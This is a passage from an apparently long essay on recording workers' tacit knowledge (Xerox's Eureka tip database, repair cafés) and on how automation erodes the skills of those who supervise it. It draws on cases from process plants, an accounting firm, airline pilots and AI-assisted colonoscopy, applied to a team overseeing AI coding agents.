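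How readily technicians took up Eureka seems to have depended on who introduced them to it. In Canada, where early copies passed between users on floppy disks, one tiger trained the others, and they trained the rest of the 1,200 technicians. In the United States, Xerox sent CDs to managers in June 1998 to hand out. The disc included a training program, but nobody demonstrated the system. It spread very slowly there until technicians who liked it persuaded their colleagues. Orr had found that technicians distrusted information from the company until somebody they knew had confirmed it, which would explain the difference. But the American operation was also far larger, and software problems had delayed it for months, so distribution by CD may not be the only reason Eureka spread slowly there. By about 2000, some 15,000 of the 19,000 technicians who had Eureka were updating it every week.

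### What the tips were worth

A fault in the DocuColor 40 copier shows what Eureka could do at its best. Around the world, these copiers were stopping intermittently with an error code for a missing signal. Engineers had changed almost every part they could think of, and Xerox had replaced half a dozen copiers. In Montreal, a technician named Gilles Robert discovered that two fifty-cent fuse holders tended to oxidise in certain conditions, which disrupted a five-volt signal. Wiping them occasionally with alcohol fixed the problem. About a month later, technicians in São Paulo who had spent three days on the same fault phoned for help. Ruddy, who happened to be in the building setting up the Brazilian version of Eureka, typed in a few keywords and found Robert's answer. Replacing the copier would have cost about $40,000.

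This is a manager's favourite example of his own system, and typical savings were much smaller. The Canadian company reported saving 5 to 8% on maintenance costs. In the French pilot, technicians saved 5% of their time and 5% of parts costs when they used Eureka to diagnose the problem, according to destinationCRM. Ruddy thought they needed it on only about a fifth of calls, because they recognised the problem immediately on the rest. He expected Eureka to save about 150,000 calls a year, worth $6 million to $8 million. Xerox handled more than a million calls a month, so the expected saving was a little over 1% of its calls.

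French service results also rose from average or below to 5–20% better than the European average, depending on the product. Eureka may have caused some of this, but a national average can improve for many reasons. None of the figures include the unpaid time technicians spent writing, reviewing and weeding out tips on top of their normal work.

The fuse-holder tip also shows which part of the work a database can take over. Once Robert had the knowledge, it was easy to write down. But his tip did not include whatever had made him suspect the fuse holders, which was what the engineers had lacked.

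### What the database left out

Cox argues that Xerox kept the easy part of what Orr had found. He compares Orr's book with a business-school case study of Eureka from 2000, which uses the term "war stories" differently. In Orr's account, technicians built a story together as they talked, which showed that they belonged to the group. In the case study, a war story was a database entry written by one person and approved by experts. It covered the machine but left out the customer and the history of the individual copier, though Orr had found that technicians knew many machines by their past troubles and the offices they stood in.

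Cox suggests that this version suited Xerox. The company offered Eureka for sale to other organizations, and a database is easier to sell than conversation over lunch. Xerox had also hired a public relations firm in 1996, which picked five research projects to improve the company's image, and Cox guesses that Eureka benefited. He had no contact with Xerox and worked only from published accounts, so his account of how the story changed is more convincing than his explanation of why. He accepts that Eureka worked and saved money.

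Some of what Cox found missing from the database could have been recorded in one. Xerox could have kept a page for each copier, with its past faults and notes on the office around it. In Collins's terms this knowledge is relational, and Eureka lacked it because its designers wanted tips that would be useful anywhere. The tips weren't only about machines, since they included an instruction to teach customers about paper curl. But Brand agrees that most of what the teams knew about handling customers was lost. He suggests this was because technicians everywhere had the same machines, while each team had its own customers.

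Conversation is harder to replace with writing. Whalen and Bobrow (2011) point out in *Communal Knowledge Sharing* that colleagues who hear a story fill in the blanks from their own experience. Unlike a writer, someone telling the story can see when a listener fails to do this. Putting the author's name on each tip helped a little, because a puzzled reader could phone the author.

The 10% savings in the French trial don't settle the dispute, because the technicians still talked to each other. Both groups had colleagues to consult, and only one also had the tips. Nobody tested technicians who had only the tips. The result is therefore a reason to give a database to technicians who already diagnose faults together, but it doesn't show whether a database could replace their conversations.

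Xerox also tried to improve conversation itself, with the portable radios in Colorado. After six months, the technicians told Orr that the radios helped with diagnosis, parts, morale and the training of newcomers. When he asked whether a message system would do as well, they said that a typed message couldn't convey the stress in someone's voice. Managers outside Colorado wanted savings in dollars, which these benefits didn't provide, and considered employing fewer technicians to pay for the radios. They also cut costs by buying weaker radios, which couldn't reach everyone in a district. Xerox eventually gave radios to all its technicians, and some ranked the radios and Eureka as the two best things the company had ever given them. But only Eureka had been tested in a trial with a control group, which may be one reason Xerox preferred to talk about the database.

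### Recording repairs as they happen

Researchers are still looking for ways to capture what repairers know. Jain, Gatare and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Role of Supportive Tools in Repair*, studied a British repair café, where volunteers mend household appliances and electronics. Jain volunteered there, and the researchers observed it for five hours on each of four Sundays and interviewed three expert repairers. Even where a repair guide existed, success depended heavily on experience that the guide didn't contain.

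One repairer said that when a certain type of radio wouldn't turn on but one of its lights did, he knew which part had failed. This would make a good Eureka tip, and an interviewer got it just by asking. Another comment was that a repairer works out the next step "subconsciously", which would be much harder to turn into an entry. The experts also disagreed about method. One liked to take a device apart immediately, while another thought just looking it over often solved the problem.

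Jain and colleagues propose tools that would let people make notes during a repair and would automatically archive their decisions. This might record details that a repairer would leave out of a tip written afterwards, including approaches that failed. The researchers describe their findings as preliminary and had not yet tried the tools, so nobody knows whether another repairer could learn from such an archive or would want to read it.

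### A log of agent failures

The software team could write its own tip about the faulty invoices. It would give the problem as invoices at the old price, the cause as the stored prices, and the solution as undoing the change that stored them and adding a test for customers who switch plans. Anyone who later sees odd totals could search for the tip, and new team members could learn from it that a seemingly harmless request about speed may affect billing. Because each tip must include a cause, the team would also notice when somebody had just told an agent to correct the invoices without finding out why they were wrong.

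Some of what the team thinks of as instinct could go into the log as well. For example, the team can count refund requests for a few months and write down what number is normal. It would be harder to record why a batch of complaints seemed strange to someone even though the number was normal.

Whoever writes an entry may also leave out the detail that matters, as the laser builders would have left out their transformer. The agent may have gone wrong because of one phrase in the request, or because the company had changed to a new model that week. The software team is better placed than the physicists because it can automatically save the request, the model's version, the agent's steps and the exact change to the program. A colleague with the time and skill to read these records can go back to them later with a different idea of what was important.

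But the log will be short. At the French technicians' rate, four people would produce about one approved tip a year. Agents that make thirty changes a day may well supply more failures than that, but the team will still collect few examples of any one kind, and some entries may have no second expert to review them. Several companies using the same agents could pool their logs. They would then face the choice Xerox made, because a tip that is useful to every company can't include much about how one company bills its customers. Someone would also need to remove outdated entries regularly, since a new model may no longer make the old mistakes.

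A log also can't include failures that nobody noticed, or explain the ones that nobody diagnosed. Even a good entry needs a reader who can tell whether today's fault is the same as last year's or only looks like it. Eureka's readers repaired copiers every day and had years of experience to judge a tip by. If the four overseers stop working on the billing code themselves, they will have less and less recent experience to base that judgement on.

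## How does automation wear away the skill of those who supervise it?

The four overseers could lose their skills because managers redesign their jobs, or they could keep the same responsibilities and forget how to do the work that the agents now do.

### Jobs that need less skill

Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), a Marxist history of work under modern management, describes how jobs were redesigned. Its main example is Frederick Taylor, who set out in 1880 to study how machinists cut metal. A machinist at a lathe relied on experience to decide how fast to turn the metal, how deep to cut and when to regrind the tool. Taylor worked with twelve such variables. Over 26 years he ran between 30,000 and 50,000 tests and turned the results into a sort of slide rule that gave the best combination for each job. His machinists then had to follow instructions based on the tests.

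Braverman drew three principles from Taylor's writings. Managers collect the workers' knowledge, move planning into the managers' own office, and use the knowledge to control each step of the work. Workers get instructions without the reasons behind them, much as Xerox's technicians did from their manuals. Taylor wanted cheaper labour as well as control. He wrote that his system would reach its full potential only when men of "smaller calibre" ran almost all the machines.

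The main objection to this account is that automation also creates skilled work. Even Taylor's system needed staff for its planning office. Braverman accepted that the growth of technical and administrative staff complicated his account, but he thought these jobs hid a long decline in the skill of the working class as a whole. Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman's Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) argues that many readers still reduce his view to the claim that work gets steadily simpler, a claim he himself called too simple.

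More recent evidence suggests that the effect depends on which tasks the machine takes over. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, found that wages rose and employment fell where automation removed the tasks that needed little expertise, and that the reverse happened where it removed the expert tasks. An MIT Sloan article about the study gives the example of bookkeepers and accounting clerks. Computers took over many of their tasks between 1980 and 2018, and the number of jobs fell by a third, but real hourly wages rose by nearly 40% because the remaining work was harder. New kinds of work also change the mix of jobs. MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* reports that 18% of US workers between 2011 and 2023 were in jobs introduced since 1970, and that such work tends to require scarce expertise. Wages are only an indirect measure of skill, but these figures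 are hard to reconcile with skill declining in every occupation.

AI could make jobs more or less skilled. In a January 2026 report, Anthropic found that people tended to use its Claude models for tasks that need more education than the average task in the economy. If people stopped doing those tasks themselves, their remaining work would be less skilled on average. A travel agent, for example, would lose the complicated planning and keep the routine ticket sales.

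The software team's jobs may have changed in the opposite way. The agents write the routine code and the four people are left with the hard diagnoses, so the job seems to need more skill than before. But they can still lose skill through disuse, because writing routine code was how they learned and remembered the billing system.

### Skill that fades through disuse

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses industrial plants where operators had once controlled the process by hand and now watched a computer do it. They still had to take over if the computer couldn't control the process, but Bainbridge argued that automation took away the conditions that had made people able to do so.

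She first argues that how well people can retrieve what they know depends on how often they use it. She asks readers to think of a subject they once passed an exam in and haven't thought about since. An operator who last dealt with a certain fault six years ago may be unable to recall what they knew about it when the alarm sounds, even if they understood it perfectly at the time.

To handle a situation nobody planned for, an operator has to understand the plant well enough to think of something new to try. Bainbridge thought that people develop this understanding only by using it and getting feedback on whether it worked. If they are only taught it in a classroom, without practical exercises, they probably won't understand or remember much of it. Someone who only watches a computer seldom gets to test an idea. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on the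 skills of former manual operators, which later generations couldn't be expected to have. If so, a company might not notice a problem until those operators retired.

Manual control deteriorates too. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. After years of monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner. He then can't easily tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault in the plant or from his own misjudged adjustment. Similarly, if an out-of-practice programmer changes the billing code and the totals are still wrong, she may not know whether she misdiagnosed the fault or made a mistake in the repair.

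Another part of the argument applies even to people whose skills are fresh. Someone controlling a plant by hand has an up-to-date picture of what it is doing and is likely to do next. This picture takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A person who takes over suddenly from a computer doesn't have that time, and has to act on very little information if the situation is urgent.

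Finally, the operator usually has to take over because something is wrong. The plant then needs unusual actions, so the operator should be more skilled and less busy than average. Instead, he is out of practice and has to work out what state the plant is in while trying to control it. He can call a supervisor, but the supervisor may not have practised either.

Strauch (2017), in a tribute also called *Ironies of Automation*, illustrates this last point with an oil pipeline that ruptured in Michigan in 2010. Alarms went off almost immediately in the control centre in Edmonton, Canada. The operators thought the cause was a column separation, a break in the flow that can occur where a pipeline rises and falls. The procedure for this is to raise the pressure, so they started the pumps twice, which pushed more oil out through the hole. They called in supervisors, who accepted the same wrong diagnosis.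 The mistake lasted more than 17 hours, until a company employee at the site told them about the rupture. More than 800,000 gallons of oil spilled. The accident shows that calling in senior people may not help, but it doesn't show that the supervisors had lost a skill, because they may never have had much practice in telling a rupture from a column separation.

Bainbridge based her argument on what psychologists knew about memory and attention, and gave no figures for how quickly skill fades. Her proposed remedies included regular periods of manual control. She also doubted that a person could check a computer that made better decisions than people do, but even daily practice would not remove that difficulty.

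### Faults that automation hides

Automation can also delay the operator's takeover until a fault has become serious. If a fault slowly pushes a temperature up, the control system keeps bringing it back down, and the operator's reading stays normal. Bainbridge wrote that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure in this way, so that the trend becomes visible only when the system can no longer correct it.

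Strauch describes a Boeing 747SP on which this happened. It was flying from Taipei to San Francisco when one of its four engines lost power at 41,000 feet. The remaining engines pushed harder on one side than on the other, which turned the nose towards the dead engine. The autopilot steered harder and harder against this to hold the course. When it reached its limit, it sounded an alert and disconnected, and the aircraft went into a steep spiral dive. The pilots regained control only seconds before it would have hit the sea, and landed safely in San Francisco.

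The investigators blamed the captain for not monitoring the instruments properly. Pilots learn to disconnect the autopilot and fly manually when an engine loses power, and if he had done so promptly, the plane would probably not have dived. But he had been watching an autopilot that appeared to be keeping the plane under control. By the time it no longer could, the crew had a much harder problem than the loss of an engine.

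The software team could have a similar problem if it used a second agent to answer customers' complaints. Whenever someone reported a wrong invoice, that agent would apologise and issue a corrected one. Refund requests would stay at their usual level, and the overseer who reads them on Thursdays would see nothing odd. The stored prices would keep producing wrong invoices, and customers who didn't check their bills would pay them. The team would find out when the company next raised its prices and there were suddenly too many complaints for the second agent to handle.

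### Three problems that look alike

The pilots of the 747SP could fly the plane but lacked an accurate picture of the situation, and they recovered it once they understood what was happening. People often confuse this loss of situation awareness with automation bias and lost skill, because in each case a person fails to correct a machine. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink list loss of situation awareness, deskilling and misuse separately in a survey of the pitfalls of automation that focuses on driving. The distinction also matters for the software team, because a remedy for one problem may not help with the others.

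Suppose one of the four has just come back from a week's holiday when the complaints about invoices arrive. She knows the billing code very well, but she doesn't know what the agents changed while she was away. With an hour and a readable list of the changes, she would probably find the stored prices. She needs a handover, or a record that shows which changes could affect billing, rather than a training course.

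A colleague had approved the change before it went live. He knows the code and would have seen the problem if someone had asked him what happens to a stored price when a customer switches plans. But every checker had passed the change, and the agent's summary described it as an improvement in speed, so he looked only for things that might affect speed. This is an example of automation bias. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) explains that people tend to anchor on an AI system's recommendation and then look for information that agrees or disagrees with it, which can lead them to confirm what they have already accepted. More practice at writing billing code might not have helped him, because he already had the knowledge but didn't use it. He might do better if he had to write down what a change could break before he saw the checkers' results or the agent's summary.

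A third member of the team has the complete list of changes and a whole afternoon to read it, and she doesn't particularly trust the agents. She reads the change that stored the prices but can't tell whether it matters, because she last worked on the billing code eighteen months ago and no longer remembers how the program calculates a bill when someone switches plans mid-month. She has lost skill and needs to practise. A better record would give her more to read without helping her understand it, and a warning not to trust the agents would only make her more anxious.

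In real cases the problems overlap. Someone who can no longer follow the code has little choice but to accept the agent's account of it, which looks like automation bias to an observer. A manager might then respond with reminders to stay vigilant. One way to find the cause is to have the person diagnose a past fault with a full record, enough time and no advice from an agent. If she succeeds, her skill is probably intact, and the team should look at how information reaches her in normal work.

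Asking people to rate themselves is less reliable. Endsley reports that an analysis of 37 studies found very little relation between how aware people thought they were of a situation and how aware they were by objective measures. In a study of Tesla drivers, 46% believed that the car's Autopilot improved their awareness, while 45% reported that they had become more complacent. Endsley suggests that both could be true, because an autopilot gives drivers more chance to look around but also lets their attention wander, so their awareness varies more. But drivers can't tell when it is low. These results concern awareness, but people may be no better at judging a skill they haven't had to use.

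### An accounting firm that forgot a task

In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues studied an accounting firm where people discovered how much they had forgotten. They call this "skill erosion" to distinguish it from the deliberate redesign of jobs that Braverman described. The firm, which they call AccComp, is based in northern Europe and has nearly 1,000 employees. One of its units does the accounts of other companies, including their fixed assets, such as buildings, machinery and cars. Accountants reduce the recorded value of these assets over time, a process called depreciation. In AccComp's country, the depreciation in a company's own accounts can differ from that in its tax return, and someone has to track the differences. If they go unadjusted for several years, the mismatch becomes large and very hard to trace. The law gives little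 practical guidance on this work, so accountants mostly learn it from experience.

In 2008 AccComp introduced a program that took over nearly all of this work. The accountants entered what each asset had cost and how it should depreciate. The program did the calculations, allocated the differences and produced a report that looked just like the official tax form. It also supplied information for answering possible questions from the tax office, and its makers updated it whenever the law changed. The accountants were still legally responsible for the reports. In 2015, after deciding to move everything to one standard accounting system, managers removed the program. The new system had no special functions for fixed assets.

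The researchers learned about this by chance. In November 2016 they were interviewing AccComp's staff about automation in general when three experienced accountants said they were struggling with fixed assets. The researchers kept returning until 2020 and held 25 interviews with 16 people. Thirteen worked at AccComp, two at the company that made the program, and one at the national association of accounting firms.

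The accountants now had to do the work in Excel, and some were unsure how. When the head of the unit asked one of them where certain figures in a tax report came from, the accountant said they came from the program's report. Some months after the change, clients and the tax office began to ask why the balance sheets didn't match. Nobody had allocated the depreciation differences, a step the accountants didn't know about because the program had always done it automatically. AccComp had to call in consultants from the program's makers to trace the errors and correct the tax reports, and one client asked how it could trust the firm's figures now.

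*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier report on the same case, adds that the differences had gone unallocated for two years. Before the change, the accountants could request features for the new system, but they didn't ask for the allocation function, partly because they hadn't realised that the old program had one. One accountant remembered talk of leaving out some "luxury feature", which turned out to be this function.

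This part of the case should worry anyone who oversees AI agents, because people who have forgotten how to do a task can look it up, but they have no reason to if they don't know it needs doing.

### Why nobody noticed

The program hardly ever made a mistake. The tax office had few questions, the auditors had no complaints, and for seven years an accountant's lack of skill would never have made a difference. The accountants' skill declined even though they weren't showing automation bias in the usual sense, since the output they accepted was correct.

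The accountants could press a key to see an explanation of what the program was doing, but they rarely did. They also had training sessions, but one accountant, Amy, recalled that she often stopped listening because the program already took care of whatever the trainer was explaining. When the tax office asked a question, another accountant copied and sent the program's suggested answer. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues suggest that the explanations may even have encouraged people to rely on the program, because they knew they could look something up if they needed to.

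Managers saw that the work was taking less time. They had appointed one accountant as the program's "key user", who attended outside courses and was responsible for passing on the lessons. The others could attend too, and nobody tested their skills. This left most of the firm's knowledge of fixed assets with one person. The key user disliked the decision to remove the program, and left soon afterwards. A team of four could easily do the same by letting one member become the billing expert.

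Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe the process as a set of feedback loops. When a task is burdensome, people look for relief. Doing the task attentively slowly builds their skill and makes it easier, while handing it to a program makes it easier at once. But relying on the program makes people complacent, and their skill declines as they stop paying attention to the steps of the task, changes in the rules and the results. The task would then be even harder to do by hand, which gives them more reason to rely on the program.

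A second loop involves management. The program improves the firm's performance, so managers see no business case for enforcing training, and the accountants become even less attentive. As long as the program works, neither loop produces any sign of trouble. The researchers think the best place to intervene is people's attention to the task, where a manager could watch for warning signs such as reports that go out unexamined. These signs are easier to observe than skill itself.

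The diagram reasonably summarises what the accountants described. But the researchers adapted it from a standard template in management theory after collecting most of the interviews, so the case can't also test it. They showed it to other professional accountants, who found it relevant and easy to understand. This is some evidence that it isn't peculiar to AccComp, though people can recognise their own experience in a diagram that is wrong about causes.

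### How the firm recovered

The accountants could still open old client records in the program. They began by extracting spreadsheets from it and trying to work out how it had made its calculations, which was enough for some of the simpler cases. They also studied the program's manual and the tax rules, and asked colleagues in other departments how to interpret the law.

AccComp ran workshops in which its accountants solved example cases, and sent them on courses at the Chamber of Commerce. This time attendance was compulsory. The accountants wrote manuals as they worked, so that the firm wouldn't have to depend on anyone's memory again. Managers also wanted team members to solve problems together and go to the team leader only as a last resort. By the middle of 2017, about two years after the firm stopped using the program, the accountants' skills were clearly improving. The firm then tried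 again to automate some of the more repetitive steps.

Recovery took a lot of time. One accountant who had mainly done general accounting now spent most of her time on fixed assets, which she didn't enjoy. The accountants asked for an automatic function in the new system, but managers refused because they thought people should have this knowledge themselves. AccComp was fortunate that it could still consult its old program, that outside experts knew how to do the work, and that people can usually take a few weeks to correct an error in a tax report. A team whose agents have written most of its billing code might find that no outside consultant has ever seen it.

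### What one case can establish

The AccComp case shows that qualified people can lose the ability to do work for which they are legally responsible without anyone noticing for years, even in a firm that offers training and uses software that can explain itself. It can't show how often or how quickly this happens. Nobody measured the accountants' skill before, during or after their use of the program. The researchers had to rely on what people remembered, and the accountants wanted the program back, which may have led them to stress how difficult life was without it. The two reports also differ on how long AccComp used the program. The later one gives seven years, and the earlier one gives more than a decade.

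The evidence also comes from very few people. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues say that only four of those they interviewed had experienced the loss of skill themselves. In their earlier report, they had found just three people who had used both systems, and one of them had never accounted for fixed assets by hand, so she had no such skill to forget. The researchers count both forgetting a skill and never learning it as skill erosion, but a firm would need to treat them differently, because someone who has forgotten needs a refresher and someone who never learned needs to start from the beginning.

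Some of the disruption would probably have happened anyway. Even an expert takes longer to do by hand what a program used to do, and the firm had planned the change badly and then lost its key user. But a heavier workload doesn't explain why accountants were unaware of a necessary step. Their unawareness is the case's strongest evidence of missing knowledge, and it doesn't depend much on anyone's memory, because the errors appeared in the balance sheets.

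Other studies of office software disagree about whether it causes a loss of skill. Some found that auditors who had long used computerised decision aids knew less about auditing. Another found no such effect among employees using company-wide business software, and a further study found that people came to know less about the task and more about the software. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues think the studies may disagree partly because the loss stays hidden while the software is running. This is plausible, but it could be used to dismiss any study that finds no loss. To settle the matter, researchers have to measure unaided performance, meaning how well people do a task without their usual automated help.

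## How much skill do experienced people lose?

Psychologists have studied how skills fade since the early twentieth century, usually by teaching people a task and testing them again after a period without practice. In 1998 Arthur and colleagues pooled the results of many such experiments. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) reports their findings that people lose skills they don't use, and that skills which depend on thought or accuracy fade faster than physical ones.

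Early reviews also agreed that people lose more the longer they go without practice, but most of the experiments had lasted only days or weeks. In *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (2023), Tatel combined 457 sources, including newer ones from medicine and sport in which people had gone months or years without using a skill. In the journal version, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), accuracy fell by about 0.08 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores are spread) for each month without practice. If that rate held for a year, someone who had been average after training would drop to about the level of the group's bottom sixth. People lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about six and a half months, and half of their gains in speed after about thirteen months. Someone out of practice may therefore still work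 quickly but make more mistakes.

These figures measure loss from the end of training, so they are a poor guide to how much skill an overseer who did the work for twenty years would lose. Tatel also counted only skills that involve movement. That excluded reciting a procedure or picking the right answer from a list, and it rules out most of diagnosis. In another meta-analysis, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, skills decayed more on tasks with heavier mental demands and on "closed-loop" tasks, which have a definite beginning and end, like a checklist. Diagnosis is mentally demanding but has no fixed sequence of steps, so it's unclear from these findings how much diagnostic skill would decay.

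### Airline pilots

Airline pilots are more like overseers, because they keep going to work while a machine does much of the flying. Some older evidence comes from pilots who had stopped flying altogether. In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, then tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and work the controls, but they had become significantly worse at thinking tasks such as remembering procedures, keeping track of completed steps and picturing where the aircraft was.

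Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, looked for the same split in pilots who still flew but left much of the work to automation. They tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator. The pilots had almost 18,000 flight hours on average, including 623 in the past year.

To test control skills, the researchers had the pilots follow a programmed route with three levels of help. At the highest level, the autopilot flew the aircraft. At the middle level, the pilot moved the controls but followed commands from a display called the flight director. At the lowest level, the pilot had neither, and only two of the 16 ever practised flying that way. Even so, during the arrival they strayed off course once in 48 chances and missed five of 48 altitude assignments by more than 300 feet, which was not significantly worse than on autopilot.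 They had more trouble after an aborted landing, when a lot happens at once, and missed 12 of 32 speed assignments in one of the two manual conditions.

The pilots also had to navigate by radio beacon, without the flight management computer that normally follows the whole route once someone has entered it. All of them had learned to do this, but none still practised it. One failed to tune in a beacon, and one failed to fly to it. The pilots also missed five of 32 altitude assignments, by an average of 4,686 feet. When they had flown the computer's route with only the basic instruments, their altitude errors had averaged 732 feet. The larger errors look more like losing track of the route or of what to do next than poor control of the plane, although with only five errors, one or two extreme cases could have produced the average.

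In a further test, the researchers secretly switched off the system that warns of instrument failures. They then made the pilot's own heading indicator and altimeter give false readings while the others in the cockpit stayed correct. Later they made every airspeed reading wrong in the same way, so comparing the dials wouldn't expose the fault. The software team has a similar problem with its invoices, because nothing sounds an alarm. Casner and colleagues report that pilots had more frequent and more serious problems recognising failures and keeping track of the flight than handling the aircraft. Casner told Inside Science that it was "flat-out intellectual work" to maintain a mental picture of the flight.

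The study's main weakness is that nobody had tested these pilots earlier in their careers. Some may never have been good at spotting a false airspeed reading, in which case they hadn't lost the skill. The study also had only 16 pilots, all volunteers. The copilot was working with the researchers and kept quiet about anything unusual, whereas a real copilot would have spoken up.

Roughly every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what kind of thing they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time on autopilot, but 7% of the time when they flew with no help. Pilots whose minds wandered more while using automation also did worse on the thinking tasks. Casner and colleagues suggest that people may keep these skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing, which would be encouraging for overseers of AI. But weaker skills could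 also cause the mind-wandering, since a pilot who finds navigation difficult may be less inclined to follow along while a computer does it.

Gan and Gan describe two other simulator studies, both of manual handling. In 2010 Ebbatson and colleagues found that airline pilots' handling was related to how much they had flown recently. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 airline pilots on a precision approach, in which the pilot lines the aircraft up with the runway by hand. Recent practice predicted their performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school did. The sample was much larger than Casner's, and the researchers selected the pilots at random, so the result doesn't depend on who volunteered. But neither study shows that practice caused the difference, since pilots who fly more may differ in other ways. If practice did cause it, the software team should care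 more about when someone last worked on the billing code than about how many years she once spent on it.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The most widely discussed measurement involving AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the proportion of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. Several companies now sell AI systems that mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination.

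Four Polish centres introduced an AI system for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. It came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, used the days without AI to see how doctors performed on their own. They compared 795 examinations from the three months before the system arrived with 648 unaided ones from the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the system arrived, to give doctors time to get used to it. The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

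The unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop, but its true size is uncertain. After the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower than before. Of the doctors with enough examinations to compare, most did worse, and four did better.

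This was an observational before-and-after comparison. The researchers didn't decide which doctors would get AI, and they had no similar centres without it to show what would have happened anyway. Anything else that changed that winter could have contributed to the fall.

The patients examined later in the study may have had fewer adenomas to find. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues point out that more of the later patients were men, who tend to have more adenomas, so if anything the detection rate should have risen. But the later patients were also slightly younger, and for more than a third of all patients the researchers didn't know the reason for the examination,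 so they could adjust only partly for such differences.

The fall was also uneven. At the centre with the highest starting rate, the rate fell by 12 points from almost 40%. The five female doctors' rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 male doctors' rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that could easily be due to chance. An unusually good three months tends to be followed by a more ordinary three months even if nobody's skill changes. Budzyń and colleagues accept that this effect, called regression to the mean, could explain the large drops at the best centres.

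With AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, no better than before they had any AI. This is also puzzling, because a randomised trial had found that the system raised detection by about a fifth. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors' own performance had fallen and AI made up for part of the loss, and that earlier trials may have exaggerated AI's benefit by comparing it with doctors who had already got worse. It is at least as plausible that the later patients had fewer adenomas, which would have lowered the rate both with and without AI.

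In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary on the study, Zhou (2025) thinks differences between the patients probably remained after the adjustments. She also notes that the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the camera, which can strongly affect what they find. If busier doctors hurried, for example, the rate would fall without any loss of skill. Zhou doubts the results apply to American doctors, whose target rate is 35%.

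### Was it a loss of skill?

Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have forgotten how to find adenomas. They had decades of experience, had used the system for only about three months and still did nearly half of their examinations without it. That is far more practice than most overseers of AI agents get. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had become less motivated and focused, and felt less responsible, when they worked without AI. They cite a laboratory experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when AI was marking it. Someone who is used to waiting for a mark may only need to start searching again.

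van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter responding to the study, offer a more favourable reading, which they call "skill reallocation". If a tool reliably spots growths, doctors may spend less effort on watching every frame and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. The letter's authors consider this harmful only if an institution doesn't preserve the skills people need when the AI is missing or wrong. The idea is reasonable, but the Polish study can't test it, because the researchers didn't measure whether the doctors had improved at anything else. Fewer patients had an adenoma found, though the average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

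Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the drop "points to a genuine change in behavior". In a later reply, published alongside the letter, they and a co-author called their work hypothesis-generating and said the field needed better trials to find out whether the effect was real. This more cautious description fits the evidence better.

### Studies that found no loss

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor did examinations before getting AI, while using it and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors found more polyps while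 they had AI, but afterwards did not do significantly better or worse than before they had it.

This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a loss. The statistical uncertainty for the experienced doctors allows a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the one in the Polish study. Three of the six did better at the end than at the beginning, and three did worse. The doctors also judged the size of polyps by eye, whereas the Polish study counted adenomas. The experienced doctors gained nothing from AI while they had it, so they may have taken little notice of it and had little opportunity to become dependent on it.

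Yuichi Mori worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies. He and his Norwegian colleagues think the results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when they were tested, while the Norwegians had stopped. Any decline may therefore disappear once the AI is gone. If so, overseers' attention might recover by itself when a company switches its agents off for a while. The Norwegian result is less encouraging about a sudden failure, when people have to take over with the habits they formed while the system was working.

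A Japanese study is harder to reconcile with the Polish one, because its doctors also worked both with and without AI during the same period. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, put AI in half of one centre's examination rooms and compared 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, matching patients between rooms with and without AI. Doctors whose detection rates started at 25% or higher continued to improve when they worked without AI, and the other doctors' rates didn't change significantly. But the study had no group of doctors who never used AI, so improvement for other reasons, such as ordinary learning, could have hidden a loss of skill.

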